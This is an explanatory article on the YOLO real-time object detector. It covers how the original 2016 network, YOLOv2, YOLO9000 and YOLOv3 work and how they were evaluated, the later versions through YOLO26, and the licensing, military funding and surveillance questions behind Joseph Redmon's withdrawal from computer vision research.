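# YOLO, the real-time object detector, and Joseph Redmon's withdrawal from computer vision

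## How the 2016 detector works and why it was fast

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a neural network that finds and names the objects in a picture fast enough to work on live video. Joseph Redmon, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, developed it with Santosh Divvala, Ross Girshick and Ali Farhadi, partly with money from the US Office of Naval Research. *You Only Look Once* (2015) first described the design. People usually mean the revised version, published in 2016 at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, when they refer to the original YOLO. Redmon gave the code away, and many others built on it. In February 2020, Redmon announced an end to their own computer vision research because of its military uses and its effects on privacy.

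Before YOLO, general-purpose detectors could be fairly accurate or fairly fast, but rarely both. YOLO traded some accuracy for much more speed.

### What a detector has to do

Object detection locates and labels individual objects in an image, whereas image classification labels the image as a whole. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, define detection as determining whether an image contains any objects from a fixed list of categories and, if so, returning the location and extent of each one. Detectors usually give these as a bounding box, an upright rectangle that fits tightly around the object. For a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, a detector should return two boxes, labeled "dog" and "bicycle", each with a confidence score.

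A predicted box almost never exactly matches the box a human annotator drew, so researchers need a rule for what is close enough. They use intersection over union (IOU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IOU is 1/3. The usual threshold is 0.5, so this prediction counts as a miss. The threshold is still fairly generous, since a box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and pass.

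The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), builds on this rule. For one class, say "dog", the evaluator ranks all the detector's dog boxes by confidence and goes down the list. A box counts as correct if it reaches the IOU threshold with a real dog that no earlier box has matched, so a second box on the same dog is an error. At each point on the list, the evaluator computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all real dogs found so far). Average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes, with a maximum of 100.

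Most of the early YOLO results use PASCAL VOC, a public set of labelled photographs with 20 object classes. A later set, COCO, has 80 classes and a stricter score, which averages over ten IOU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. AP50 is the score at the 0.5 threshold alone. The average can be much lower than AP50. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) reports an AP50 of 35.9 and an average of 19.7 for one detector on COCO.

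Speed is the number of images the system processes each second, given in frames per second (FPS). Redmon and colleagues call 30 FPS or more "real-time".

### Sliding windows and region proposals

An obvious way to build a detector is to run a classifier across the whole image. The deformable parts model (DPM), widely used before neural networks became dominant, did this with a sliding window. A classifier scored one rectangle of the image after another, then repeated the sweep at several scales. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of windows grows quadratically with the number of pixels. Trying different window sizes and shapes multiplies that number.

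*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2014) introduced R-CNN, which narrowed the search to about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. It found these regions with Selective Search, an algorithm that merges similar neighbouring patches into larger ones. A convolutional neural network, the kind of model that had just transformed image classification, then processed each region separately. R-CNN scored 53.3 mAP on PASCAL VOC 2012, a relative improvement of more than 30% on the best earlier result.

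R-CNN was also very slow, taking 47 seconds per image on a graphics processor (GPU) with a large network, by Girshick's measurement. It ran the network separately on each region, which repeated much of the same work because the regions overlapped heavily. The network that extracted features, the classifiers that scored them and the model that adjusted the final boxes also had to be trained separately, each with its own objective.

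Girshick's own Fast R-CNN removed most of the repetition by running the convolutional layers once over the whole image and cutting the features for each region out of the shared result. This reduced the network's share of the time to 0.32 seconds, and Selective Search became the bottleneck. *G-CNN* (2015), a paper on a rival detector, reports 1.83 seconds for the proposals and 0.22 for a compressed Fast R-CNN, so generating proposals took about nine tenths of the time. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) replaced Selective Search with a small network that reuses the detector's own features. This cut the time for proposals to about 10 milliseconds, and the whole system took 198.

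Even so, Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying them. YOLO has no first stage.

### One pass over a grid

Redmon and colleagues treated detection as regression. A single network takes in pixels and outputs a fixed-size block of numbers that encodes the positions and labels of all the objects at once.

YOLO first resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels. The image then passes through 24 convolutional layers, which apply small learned filters across it, and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Because of the fully connected layers, each prediction can draw on the entire image, whereas an R-CNN classifier receives only a cropped region.

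The output corresponds to a 7-by-7 grid over the image, with each cell covering 64 by 64 pixels. The cell that contains an object's centre is "responsible" for that object, meaning that only this cell is trained to predict it, even if the object covers other cells. Each cell predicts two boxes, each described by five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width, its height and a confidence. The cell also predicts a probability for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, and its two boxes share these probabilities. This gives 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers per cell, and a 7 × 7 × 30 block with 98 boxes for the whole image.

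The draft of June 2015 had one box per cell. With two, the boxes can specialise, because during training each true box is assigned to whichever predicted box overlaps it more. One may become better at tall shapes and the other at wide ones.

Confidence has a definite meaning here. It is the network's estimate of the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, multiplied by the IOU between the box and the true one. The class probabilities are conditional: given that there is an object, how likely is it to be a dog? Multiplying the two gives the score for a class:

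Pr(dog | object) × Pr(object) × IOU = Pr(dog) × IOU

A box therefore gets a high score for "dog" only if a dog is probably there and the box probably fits it. If the cell's conditional probability for "dog" is 0.9 and the box's confidence is 0.7, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Most of the 98 boxes score close to zero, and the software drops them; the default cut-off for display is 0.2, according to *YOLO*, Redmon's project page for the first version. The remaining boxes may include duplicates, since several cells can produce good boxes for a large object near the edge of a cell. Non-maximal suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting others that overlap it too much, and repeating with the next highest-scoring box that remains. This step adds 2 to 3 points of mAP in YOLO, but is less critical than it is for R-CNN. One referee of the 2015 draft, whose report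 Redmon later posted with the others in *Reviews*, objected that the step sits badly with the paper's promise of a single pass without post-processing. The objection to the wording seems fair, but the step does not affect the speed much, because processing 98 boxes takes little computation compared with running the network.

### A worked example

Suppose a dog's true box is 112 pixels wide and 224 high, with its centre at pixel (200, 240) of the resized image. Each cell is 64 pixels across, and 200 / 64 = 3.125, so the centre lies an eighth of the way across column 3, counting from 0. Vertically, 240 / 64 = 3.75, so it lies three quarters of the way down row 3. The cell at column 3, row 3 is therefore responsible for the dog, although the box overlaps eight cells.

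The network should give 0.125 and 0.75 for the centre, since it measures position from the corner of the cell. It measures size against the whole image, so the width is 112 / 448 = 0.25 and the height is 224 / 448 = 0.5. All four numbers lie between 0 and 1 for any object. To draw the box, the software reverses the arithmetic, so the first centre coordinate is (3 + 0.125) × 64 = 200.

### What the training penalises

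Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong its output is. YOLO's loss is a sum of squared errors with five terms. In the list below, a hat marks the network's prediction and C stands for confidence.

- Position: 5 × [(x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)²], for each responsible box.
- Size: 5 × [(√w − √ŵ)² + (√h − √ĥ)²], again for each responsible box.
- Confidence where there is an object: (C − Ĉ)², for each responsible box, with the actual IOU as the target C.
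- Confidence everywhere else: 0.5 × (C − Ĉ)², for every other box, with 0 as the target.
- Class: the sum of (p − p̂)² over the 20 classes, for each cell that contains an object's centre.

If the network put the dog's centre 6.4 pixels too far to the right, x̂ would be 0.225 instead of 0.125, and the position term would be 5 × 0.1² = 0.05.

The loss function multiplies coordinate errors by 5 and confidence errors in boxes without an object by 0.5 to partly correct an imbalance. An image with one object has one responsible box and 97 others whose confidence should be zero. With equal weights, the gradients from those 97 can overwhelm the gradient from the responsible box, and training may become unstable.

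The loss uses the square roots of width and height because a given error in pixels matters more for a small box. If the prediction is 10 pixels too wide, a 40-pixel box falls to an IOU of 0.8, while a 400-pixel box stays near 0.98. Plain squared error penalizes both equally. With square roots, the penalty is about nine times as large for the 40-pixel box. "You Only Look Once" describes this as a partial fix.

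The design is simple to run, but it took a good deal of tuning, and its loss was not derived from theory. In their reply to the referees, also in *Reviews*, Redmon and his co-authors write that they chose the square root because it worked best on validation data. Optimising IOU directly had given results around 10 points of mAP worse. The training recipe mattered too. On the 2015 draft, a single learning rate gave 48.7 mAP, a schedule of several rates gave 55.9, and training the network to predict IOU raised it to 58.8.

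### Speed against accuracy

The paper's main comparison uses PASCAL VOC 2007. The last column below adds the distance a car travelling at 50 km/h covers while the detector processes one image.

| Detector | mAP | FPS | Distance per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100Hz DPM | 16.0 | 100 | 0.14 m |
| 30Hz DPM | 26.1 | 30 | 0.46 m |
| Fast YOLO | 52.7 | 155 | 0.09 m |
| YOLO | 63.4 | 45 | 0.31 m |
| Faster R-CNN, smaller network | 62.1 | 18 | 0.77 m |
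| Faster R-CNN, larger network | 73.2 | 7 | 2.0 m |
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | 0.5 | 28 m |

Fast YOLO is a cut-down version with nine convolutional layers instead of 24. It is twice as accurate as the 30Hz DPM and runs at five times the speed. The comparison is not quite even, because the DPM systems trained only on the 2007 images, while both YOLO models also trained on those from 2012. But the extra images raised Fast R-CNN's score by only about three points in Girshick's experiments, so they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

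A detector running at half a frame per second takes two seconds to process an image, and in that time a car travelling at about 50 km/h covers 28 metres. In *How computers learn to recognize objects instantly*, a TED talk with a live demonstration, Redmon (2017) also noted that the scene has changed by the time a two-second detector produces its boxes. Redmon would not want even a detector running at five frames per second driving their car. At 45 frames per second, the car moves about 30 centimetres between results.

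YOLO's speed advantage depends on which detector it is compared with. The abstract of the 2015 draft put it at hundreds to thousands of times. That holds for R-CNN, which took 47 seconds per image, making YOLO roughly 2,000 times faster. The factor is 90 for Fast R-CNN and about six for the more accurate Faster R-CNN, which came out in the same month as the draft. (These figures come from different graphics cards, so small differences mean little; *Faster R-CNN* implies 5 FPS where Redmon and colleagues measured 7.) A referee also pointed out that real-time face detectors had existed since 2001. Redmon and colleagues replied that such systems detect only one kind of object and can be heavily optimised for it, and they agreed to reword the claim. YOLO's advance was narrower than the draft claimed but still substantial, since it was the first general-purpose detector in the comparison to pass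 30 FPS with an accuracy anywhere near that of the R-CNN family.

YOLO's speed also depended on a good GPU. On a Titan X, a high-end card of the time, Redmon ran the 10,991 test images of VOC 2012 in 250 seconds. Selective Search would have needed about six hours just to propose regions for them. On an ordinary processor, the same network took 6 to 12 seconds per image, according to the project page.

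SSD, another one-stage detector, soon overtook YOLO, reaching 74.3 mAP at 59 FPS according to Liu and colleagues. This suggests that YOLO lost accuracy because of its particular design rather than because it worked in a single pass.

### Where it goes wrong, and where it holds up

Redmon and colleagues sorted the most confident predictions from YOLO and Fast R-CNN by type of error. A localization error is a box with the right label that overlaps the object too little, with an IOU between 0.1 and 0.5. A background error is a box with little or no overlap with any object, meaning an IOU below 0.1.

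Localization errors made up more of YOLO's mistakes than all other kinds combined. Fast R-CNN placed its boxes much more accurately, but 13.6% of its top detections were background, almost three times YOLO's rate. This difference is consistent with the two designs. Fast R-CNN classifies about 2,000 regions largely by their own contents, and a patch of background can look like an object without its surroundings. YOLO uses the surrounding context but places its boxes using only a coarse grid.

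Combining YOLO with Fast R-CNN gives further evidence that the two detectors fail in different ways. Raising the score of Fast R-CNN boxes that YOLO also found increased mAP on VOC 2007 from 71.8 to 75.0. Combining the best Fast R-CNN model with other versions of Fast R-CNN added at most 0.6. The combination with YOLO is as slow as Fast R-CNN.

The results on artwork are more surprising. Redmon and his co-authors tested detectors trained only on photographs on finding people in paintings. YOLO's average precision for the class "person" fell from 59.2 on photographs to 53.3 on a set of Picasso's pictures, while R-CNN's fell from 54.2 to 10.4. DPM started lower but fell only from 43.2 to 37.8. On People-Art, a broader collection, YOLO scored 45, DPM 32 and R-CNN 26.

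"You Only Look Once" gives two reasons why YOLO handles paintings better than R-CNN. Selective Search, which R-CNN uses to propose regions, suits natural images and proposes poor regions on paintings. YOLO and DPM both capture the shape and layout of a figure, which differ less between photographs and paintings than texture does. This explanation is plausible, but the test compares whole systems, so it cannot separate the two effects. It also covers only one class and uses the original R-CNN rather than the newer versions. The result is encouraging but rather limited evidence that YOLO copes with pictures unlike its training data.

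The paper acknowledges YOLO's weaknesses, most clearly with small objects. On VOC 2012, YOLO scored 81.4 for cats and 22.7 for bottles. The network loses fine detail as it repeatedly shrinks the image down to the grid. It also has trouble with objects in unusual proportions because it learns box shapes entirely from the training data. The next version used anchor boxes, which are preset shapes that the network only has to adjust.

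The detector also struggles with groups of objects, such as flocks of small birds, because each cell predicts only two boxes and one set of class probabilities. Both boxes therefore share a class, so if a cyclist and a bicycle have their centres within the same 64-pixel square, the network cannot properly detect both.

The referees asked whether a finer grid would help. In their reply, the authors calculated that a 7-by-7 grid with one object per cell could find at most 93.1% of the objects in the data, against 98.0% for a 14-by-14 grid. But when they trained other grids, 9 by 9 scored 56.8 mAP and 5 by 5 scored 53.3, both below the 58.8 of the 7-by-7 version. One referee had suspected that finer grids would have too few training examples per cell, which may explain the 9-by-9 result. PASCAL VOC is also an easy test in this respect, with about 2.5 labelled objects per image, compared with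 7.3 in COCO. Liu and colleagues thought it unclear how well the first YOLO would do on images that crowded.

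## What YOLO9000, YOLOv3 and later versions changed

Redmon and Farhadi published a second version, YOLOv2, in December 2016. They designed it to place boxes more accurately and miss fewer objects than the original. The same paper introduced YOLO9000, a variant that can identify more than 9,000 kinds of object. Redmon's last version, YOLOv3, came out in 2018. Other teams have since released versions under the YOLO name, up to YOLO26.

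### From 63.4 to 78.6

YOLOv2 combines separate improvements, several of them borrowed from other work. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) gives the PASCAL VOC 2007 score after each step. Each row below includes the changes above it, so the gains might differ if the changes were added in another order.

| Change | mAP | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original YOLO | 63.4 | |
| Batch normalization | 65.8 | +2.4 |
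| Higher-resolution pretraining | 69.5 | +3.7 |
| Anchor boxes, no fully connected layers | 69.2 | −0.3 |
| New base network | 69.6 | +0.4 |
| Box shapes from k-means, bounded locations | 74.4 | +4.8 |
| Finer features from an earlier layer | 75.4 | +1.0 |
| Multi-scale training | 76.8 | +1.4 |
| Larger input image | 78.6 | +1.8 |

Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs during training so that their average and spread stay steady across batches of images, which makes training more stable.

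The detector starts from a pretrained classifier. In the original YOLO, this classifier was trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and then had to adapt to detection and to 448-pixel images at the same time. Redmon and Farhadi separated the two changes. They first trained the classifier at 448 pixels for ten more passes over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained it for detection.

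Redmon and Farhadi took anchor boxes, the preset shapes that the network adjusts, from Faster R-CNN. They also removed the fully connected layers and moved to a 13-by-13 grid on a 416-pixel image. They chose an odd number so that a single cell would cover the middle of the image, where large objects tend to be. Each anchor box has its own class probabilities, so a cyclist and a bicycle centred in the same cell no longer have to share a label.

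This step slightly lowered mAP but raised recall from 81% to 88%. The number of boxes had risen from 98 to more than a thousand, so fewer objects went without one. Redmon and Farhadi took the higher recall to mean that the model had more room to improve. That seems right, because better training can improve the ranking of boxes but can't help detect an object that no box covers.

The Faster R-CNN team had picked its anchor shapes by hand. Redmon and Farhadi took theirs from the training data with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into k groups and represents each group by its centre. The usual distance measure gives large boxes too much weight, so they used

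d = 1 − IOU

A 100-by-200 box and a 100-by-100 box, laid over each other, have an IOU of 0.5 and therefore a distance of 0.5. A 10-by-20 box and a 10-by-10 box have the same distance, although their heights differ by 10 pixels rather than 100. Five shapes chosen by k-means with this distance fitted the objects in VOC 2007 as well as nine hand-picked ones, with an average IOU of 61.0% against 60.9%. Nine k-means shapes reached 67.2%, but Redmon and Farhadi used five to keep the model simple.

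The other half of that step dealt with instability. Faster R-CNN's formula lets the network move a box by any multiple of its width, so early in training a box can land anywhere in the image. YOLOv2 keeps the centre of each box inside its own cell. The network outputs five numbers per box, and the software decodes them as follows:

- Centre: b_x = σ(t_x) + c_x and b_y = σ(t_y) + c_y
- Size: b_w = p_w × e^(t_w) and b_h = p_h × e^(t_h)
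- Confidence: σ(t_o)

Here c_x and c_y are the cell's column and row, p_w and p_h are the anchor box's width and height, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

For example, the network might output 1.1, −1.1, 0.405, 0 and 2.2 for an anchor box 2 cells wide and 4 high in the cell at column 6, row 4. Since σ(1.1) is about 0.75 and σ(−1.1) about 0.25, the centre of the predicted box is at (6.75, 4.25) in cells. Each cell is 32 pixels across, so the centre is at (216, 136) in pixels. The width is 2 × e^0.405, or about 3 cells (96 pixels), and the height is 4 × e^0, or 4 cells (128 pixels). The confidence is σ(2.2), about 0.9.

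Multi-scale training was possible because YOLOv2 has no fully connected layers and can therefore accept images of different sizes. Every ten batches, the training program switched to a new random size between 320 and 608 pixels. The same weights can then run fast on small images or more accurately on large ones. On a Titan X, YOLOv2 scored 69.0 mAP at 91 FPS with 288-pixel images, 76.8 at 67 FPS with 416-pixel images and 78.6 at 40 FPS with 544-pixel images.

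This is a large advance over the original YOLO, but a smaller one over SSD, the rival one-stage detector. SSD300 had already reached 74.3 mAP, at 46 FPS by Redmon and Farhadi's measurement. Liu and colleagues give 59 FPS, as timings depend heavily on the set-up. YOLOv2 came close to that accuracy, at 73.7 mAP, while running at 81 FPS, roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. On COCO, its average score of 21.6 was below SSD300's 23.2 and well below the 26.8 of the larger SSD512. It still had trouble with small objects on COCO, although its score for bottles on VOC 2012 was 51.8, more than double the original YOLO's 22.7.

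### YOLO9000 and the tree of words

Drawing boxes around objects in an image costs much more than naming them, so detection datasets had at most a few hundred classes, while classification datasets had tens of thousands. Redmon and Farhadi wanted to use COCO to teach a detector to locate objects and ImageNet to teach it to name them.

The COCO and ImageNet labels can't be merged directly, because COCO has one label for "dog" and ImageNet has more than a hundred for breeds. A standard classifier uses a softmax, a function that makes the probabilities of all classes sum to 1. This treats the classes as mutually exclusive, but a Norfolk terrier is also a dog.

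WordTree solves this by arranging the labels in a hierarchy, which Redmon and Farhadi built from WordNet, a database of how words relate. WordNet is not a tree, since "dog" comes under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Where a concept had several routes to the top, they kept the one that added the fewest links to the tree.

At each point in the tree, the network estimates only the probabilities of the next branches, with a separate softmax for each group of siblings. Multiplying along the path gives the probability of a label:

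Pr(Norfolk terrier) = Pr(Norfolk terrier | terrier) × Pr(terrier | hunting dog) × … × Pr(physical object)

The last factor is the detector's estimate that the box contains an object. Suppose the product down to "dog" is 0.8, the probabilities along the branches from "dog" to "terrier" multiply to 0.6, and the probability of "Norfolk terrier" given "terrier" is 0.3. The three labels then have probabilities of 0.8, 0.48 and 0.144. The software follows the most probable branch at every fork and stops when the probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 it would return "dog", which is a sensible answer when the breed is unclear.

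Adding the hierarchy's 369 intermediate concepts to the 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet classification lowered the share of correct first guesses only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.9%.

For YOLO9000, Redmon and Farhadi combined COCO with the 9,000 largest ImageNet classes and a few others, for a total of 9,418 classes. An image with boxes trains the whole detector. For an image with only a label, the training program finds the box with the highest probability for that label and corrects its class probabilities. It also assumes that this box overlaps the real object with an IOU of at least 0.3. A label such as "dog" does not change the probabilities of individual breeds, because it contains no information about breed.

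On the ImageNet detection task, which has 200 classes, YOLO9000 scored 19.7 mAP overall and 16.0 on the 156 classes for which it had no labelled boxes in training. These figures imply a score of about 33 on the other 44 classes, which COCO also covers, so the lack of labelled boxes probably reduced its accuracy considerably.

Scores also varied widely across the 156 classes, from 0.0 to 61.0. The detector did well on new animal species because COCO has boxes for several animals, and what it learned from those carried over. It did badly on clothing. Redmon and Farhadi explain that COCO's boxes go around whole people, so the detector had no examples of sunglasses or swimming trunks as separate objects. The method was much better at teaching the detector new names for the kinds of thing it could already find than at teaching it to find new kinds. The test left out most of the 9,418 classes,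 so "over 9000" is the size of the detector's vocabulary, not a measure of how many classes it detects well.

### YOLOv3

Redmon and Farhadi (2018) presented the next version in *YOLOv3*, a jokey technical report released in April 2018. They made modest claims, credited most of the good ideas to other people, and ended with a warning about harmful uses of computer vision.

The most important change was to predict boxes on three grids instead of one. With a 416-pixel image, the grids have 13, 26 and 52 cells on a side, and each cell predicts three boxes. That makes

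3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 boxes

compared with 98 in the original. The coarse grid handles large objects and the fine one small objects. Early layers of a network preserve detail but carry little information about what an object is, and late layers do the reverse. YOLOv3 therefore enlarges the late features and joins them to earlier ones before making predictions on the finer grids. On COCO's small objects, the score rose from YOLOv2's 5.0 to 18.3.

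YOLOv3 also dropped the softmax. It makes an independent yes-or-no estimate for each class, so one box can be labeled both "woman" and "person", as some newer datasets require.

The new base network, Darknet-53, has 53 convolutional layers, with shortcuts that let information skip some of them. It classified ImageNet pictures about as accurately as ResNet-152, a standard network of the time, and ran twice as fast, at 78 FPS against 37. Redmon and Farhadi had given up some speed for accuracy, as Darknet-53 was less than half as fast as YOLOv2's base network, which ran at 171 FPS.

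YOLOv3's main result was an AP50 of 57.9 on COCO at 51 milliseconds per image on a Titan X. RetinaNet, a more accurate but slower one-stage detector, took 198 milliseconds to reach 57.5. YOLOv3's speed was just under 20 FPS, below the 30 FPS that Redmon had earlier called real-time. With 320-pixel images, it took 22 milliseconds, or about 45 FPS, and its COCO average was 28.2.

### The argument over the COCO score

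YOLOv3 looked much weaker on COCO's main score, which averages over IOU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It reached 33.0, while the best RetinaNet reached 40.8. The gap comes mostly from YOLOv3's boxes fitting objects less tightly. That RetinaNet led by 3.2 points at a threshold of 0.5 and by 9.7 at 0.75.

Redmon's main complaint about the stricter score was that COCO's creators had not justified the change. An earlier study cited in the report found that people struggle to tell an IOU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye, so he saw no clear reason for finer differences to count for so much. PASCAL VOC's creators had deliberately set a low threshold because human annotators draw boxes imprecisely. Redmon also argued that putting more weight on tight boxes puts less on correct labels, although a wrong label is a more obvious mistake than a slightly shifted box.

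A Reddit commenter called these arguments a bit weak. In a rebuttal added to the report, Redmon partly agreed, admitting to looking for a way to make an "alright" result seem better, but also extended the criticism to mAP itself. mAP depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes within each class, so a detector can produce many false boxes without lowering its score if they all rank below the correct ones. Redmon suggested ranking the boxes of all classes together, or scoring each image separately and averaging the scores.

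Redmon's point about annotators is strongest at the highest IOU thresholds. For a box 100 pixels wide, an IOU of 0.95 allows a sideways error of less than 3 pixels, and people probably don't draw boxes that precisely. The evidence about human eyesight is less helpful, because it concerns thresholds below the ones in dispute. How tight a box needs to be depends on the job. A loose box is good enough for counting zebras, but probably not for guiding a robot's gripper. Researchers still kept the COCO average, and it is the main score for all the 2026 detectors described below.

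### Who carried the name on

Redmon stopped computer vision research in February 2020. Alexey Bochkovskiy sent him a draft of the next version, YOLOv4, in early April and released it on 23 April, according to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (Wang and Liao, 2024). Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao co-wrote YOLOv4 with Bochkovskiy, so they are describing their own work. YOLOv4 combined many recent techniques, including some that lengthen training without slowing detection. It needed only one GPU to train to an accuracy for which, by their account, other detectors had needed more than 128.

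Ultralytics, a company founded by Glenn Jocher, released YOLOv5 in June 2020. The company built it from a version of YOLOv3 written in PyTorch, a programming framework, rather than from YOLOv4. Some developers objected to the name because the model had no paper and did not clearly improve on YOLOv4. The objection had some merit. Wang and Liao write that when Ultralytics first made the code public, it performed slightly worse than a strengthened YOLOv3, and that the company added components from YOLOv4 and its follow-up before the first official release. But they also call YOLOv5 the most popular platform for developing YOLO models, and attribute its popularity to continuous maintenance.

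Nobody controlled the numbering, so a higher-numbered version is not necessarily a successor to the one before it. YOLOv6 came from the Chinese company Meituan, YOLOv7 from the YOLOv4 team and YOLOv10 from Tsinghua University. The YOLOv7 paper came out two months before the YOLOv6 paper. Ultralytics made YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26. The company says its models are used more than 4.6 billion times a day, in a press release reproduced in IT Business Net's *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026).

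### Real-time detection in 2026

Ultralytics released YOLO26 on 14 January 2026. In November, according to the company, YOLO26 was still its newest available model, and it had announced YOLO27 without a launch date. The main change in YOLO26 is that it no longer needs non-maximal suppression. That step took little time with the original YOLO's 98 boxes, but a modern YOLO starts from 8,400 on a 640-pixel image. The step can also be awkward to run on phones and other small devices.

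*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops an idea from YOLOv10 by training the network to work without non-maximal suppression. One of the network's two output branches learns to predict several boxes for every object, which gives it plenty of examples to learn from, while the other learns to predict exactly one. Training gradually shifts its emphasis from the many-box branch to the one-box branch, and by default only the one-box branch runs when the detector is used. By Ultralytics' figures, this lowers the largest model's score on COCO slightly, from 57.5 with non-maximal suppression to 56.9 without it.

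YOLO26 also simplifies the model by going back to one number for each side of a box, where recent versions had used 16. A very small object can fall between the points of the finest grid, and under earlier training rules the network then learned nothing from it. YOLO26 enlarges such objects when assigning them to grid points, but still trains the network to predict a box of the true size.

YOLO's strongest rivals are detection transformers. These start with a fixed set of "queries", each of which is trained to return one object or none, so they do not need non-maximal suppression either. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the first real-time detector to score above 60 on COCO, counting anything up to 40 milliseconds per image as real-time. RF-DETR builds on DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images from the internet. Its training covers thousands of network configurations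 at once, and users can pick the one that suits their hardware.

Robinson and colleagues also object that YOLO developers often leave non-maximal suppression out of their timings. When Robinson's team tested the medium YOLO11, it scored 48.3 in 5.2 milliseconds, compared with the published 51.5 in 4.7 milliseconds. The team competes with YOLO's developers, but its point about timing is fair, though it applies less to YOLO26.

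In September 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GTR*, timed several detectors on one graphics card, an RTX 4090. These are the results for three detectors at the X size (RF-DETR also comes in a larger version, the one that passed 60):

| Detector | COCO average | AP50 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-X | 56.9 | 74.1 | 3.09 ms |
| RF-DETR-X | 58.6 | 77.4 | 3.24 ms |
| GTR-X | 59.4 | 77.3 | 2.12 ms |

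YOLO26-X therefore processes about 320 images a second on this card, with a COCO average 24 points above YOLOv3's. Much of the extra speed comes from newer hardware. GTR, Feng and colleagues' own detector, is faster and more accurate. A transformer normally compares every patch of the image with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of patches. GTR instead scans the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary, so the computation grows only in proportion to their number. Extra training data also contributes a good deal to its accuracy. Without pretraining on Objects365, another set of images with boxes, GTR-X scores 56.2. Feng and colleagues measured the times themselves but took the rivals' accuracy from published sources.

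YOLO is no longer clearly ahead on speed or accuracy. Jocher and colleagues attribute its lasting popularity partly to convenience, because it uses standard operations that run on many kinds of chip, while transformers can be harder to move between devices.

Detectors without non-maximal suppression rely on a learned rule of one box per object, which direct edits to a trained model's weights can disrupt. In *Reparameterizing Your Object Detectors for Weight Space Programming*, Wang (2026) found that a simple edit of this kind made the small YOLO26 produce 299 false boxes on a single photograph. Wang's more careful method improved the COCO average in all 26 settings tested, but by at most 0.16 points.

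Developers have also returned to the problem YOLO9000 addressed, the cost of labelling images. YOLOE-26, an extension of YOLO26, looks for objects that a user describes in words. On 2 December 2026, Ultralytics launched separate vision-language models, which process both images and text, for the same purpose. These models can draw the boxes on a customer's images, and the customer can then check the boxes and use them to train a smaller, faster YOLO model. The company says its vision-language models are up to 12 times as fast as leading general-purpose AI models.

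## Use in surveillance and in weapons

YOLO spread because it was free and easy to run and adapt. These qualities also suit it to both civilian and military use. The US Navy helped pay for the original research, and armies now use computer vision widely. It is much harder to establish which surveillance systems and weapons run YOLO, because the public accounts described below do not name the detector.

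### Why it spread

Redmon and colleagues released their code together with pretrained weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. This saved users a lot of work, because the first stage of training alone had taken about a week. Redmon's project page, *YOLO*, gives three commands for downloading and compiling the software. A user then needs only a file of weights to start detecting objects.

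The ready-made detector already recognizes much of what a surveillance operator might look for, since the 20 PASCAL VOC classes include people, cars, buses and boats. Users can retrain it to detect other objects, and the procedure is the same for military vehicles as for ripe fruit. With three new classes in place of the original 20, each cell of the original grid would output 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 numbers instead of 30, and the user would continue training from the existing weights on labelled pictures of the new objects.

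The first YOLO needed a high-end GPU to process live video at 45 frames per second, but many uses do not require that speed. The maintained version of Redmon's software, Darknet/YOLO, also runs without a GPU on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. Programmers can build it into their own applications as a library, so people who use the finished product may not know which detector it contains.

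### Licences and military use

Redmon's licences did not rule out military use. The Linux distribution Debian carries a 2018 copy of Darknet with seven licence files. They include two standard open-source licences, MIT and the GPL, and a file with the same name and size as Hocevar's *Do What the Fuck You Want to Public License* (2004). None of these three licences limits what people may use the code for.

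Ultralytics offers its YOLO models under either of two licences. The free one, AGPL-3.0, suits people willing to publish the source code of their entire project, according to Ultralytics' *License YOLO*. Companies that want to keep their code private pay for an enterprise licence.

Ultralytics' *Responsible Use Policy* bans surveillance for repression, surveillance without consent and discriminatory targeting. It does not ban military use, but the company must approve military and defence applications before it signs a commercial contract. The same requirement applies to police identification or tracking of individuals and to large-scale surveillance. Banned surveillance seems hard to distinguish from surveillance the company could approve, because few large camera networks have the consent of everyone they record.

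Ultralytics applies the policy to users of the free version too, and claims the right to end their licences if they break it. This would be difficult to enforce, because the AGPL does not restrict what the software is used for and its permissions are irrevocable for anyone who meets its conditions, so a user could dispute the termination. Ultralytics would also have to find out about the use first, and an army that downloads the code and runs it on its own machines has no contract for the company to review.

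The same problem affects sanctions. Ultralytics does not sell to customers in Russia, Belarus, Iran or North Korea, among other places, but its free code is public, and the company says its models have been downloaded more than 250 million times.

### Navy money and "basic research"

YOLO's military connection predates any known deployment. In their 2016 paper, Redmon and colleagues acknowledge partial support from Office of Naval Research grant N00014-13-1-0720, the National Science Foundation and an Allen Distinguished Investigator Award. The "13" in the grant number is the fiscal year of the award, so the grant probably predates YOLO by about two years. The Navy was therefore funding a line of research rather than buying this detector. The paper mentions only civilian applications: self-driving cars, devices that describe a scene to the user, and general-purpose robots.

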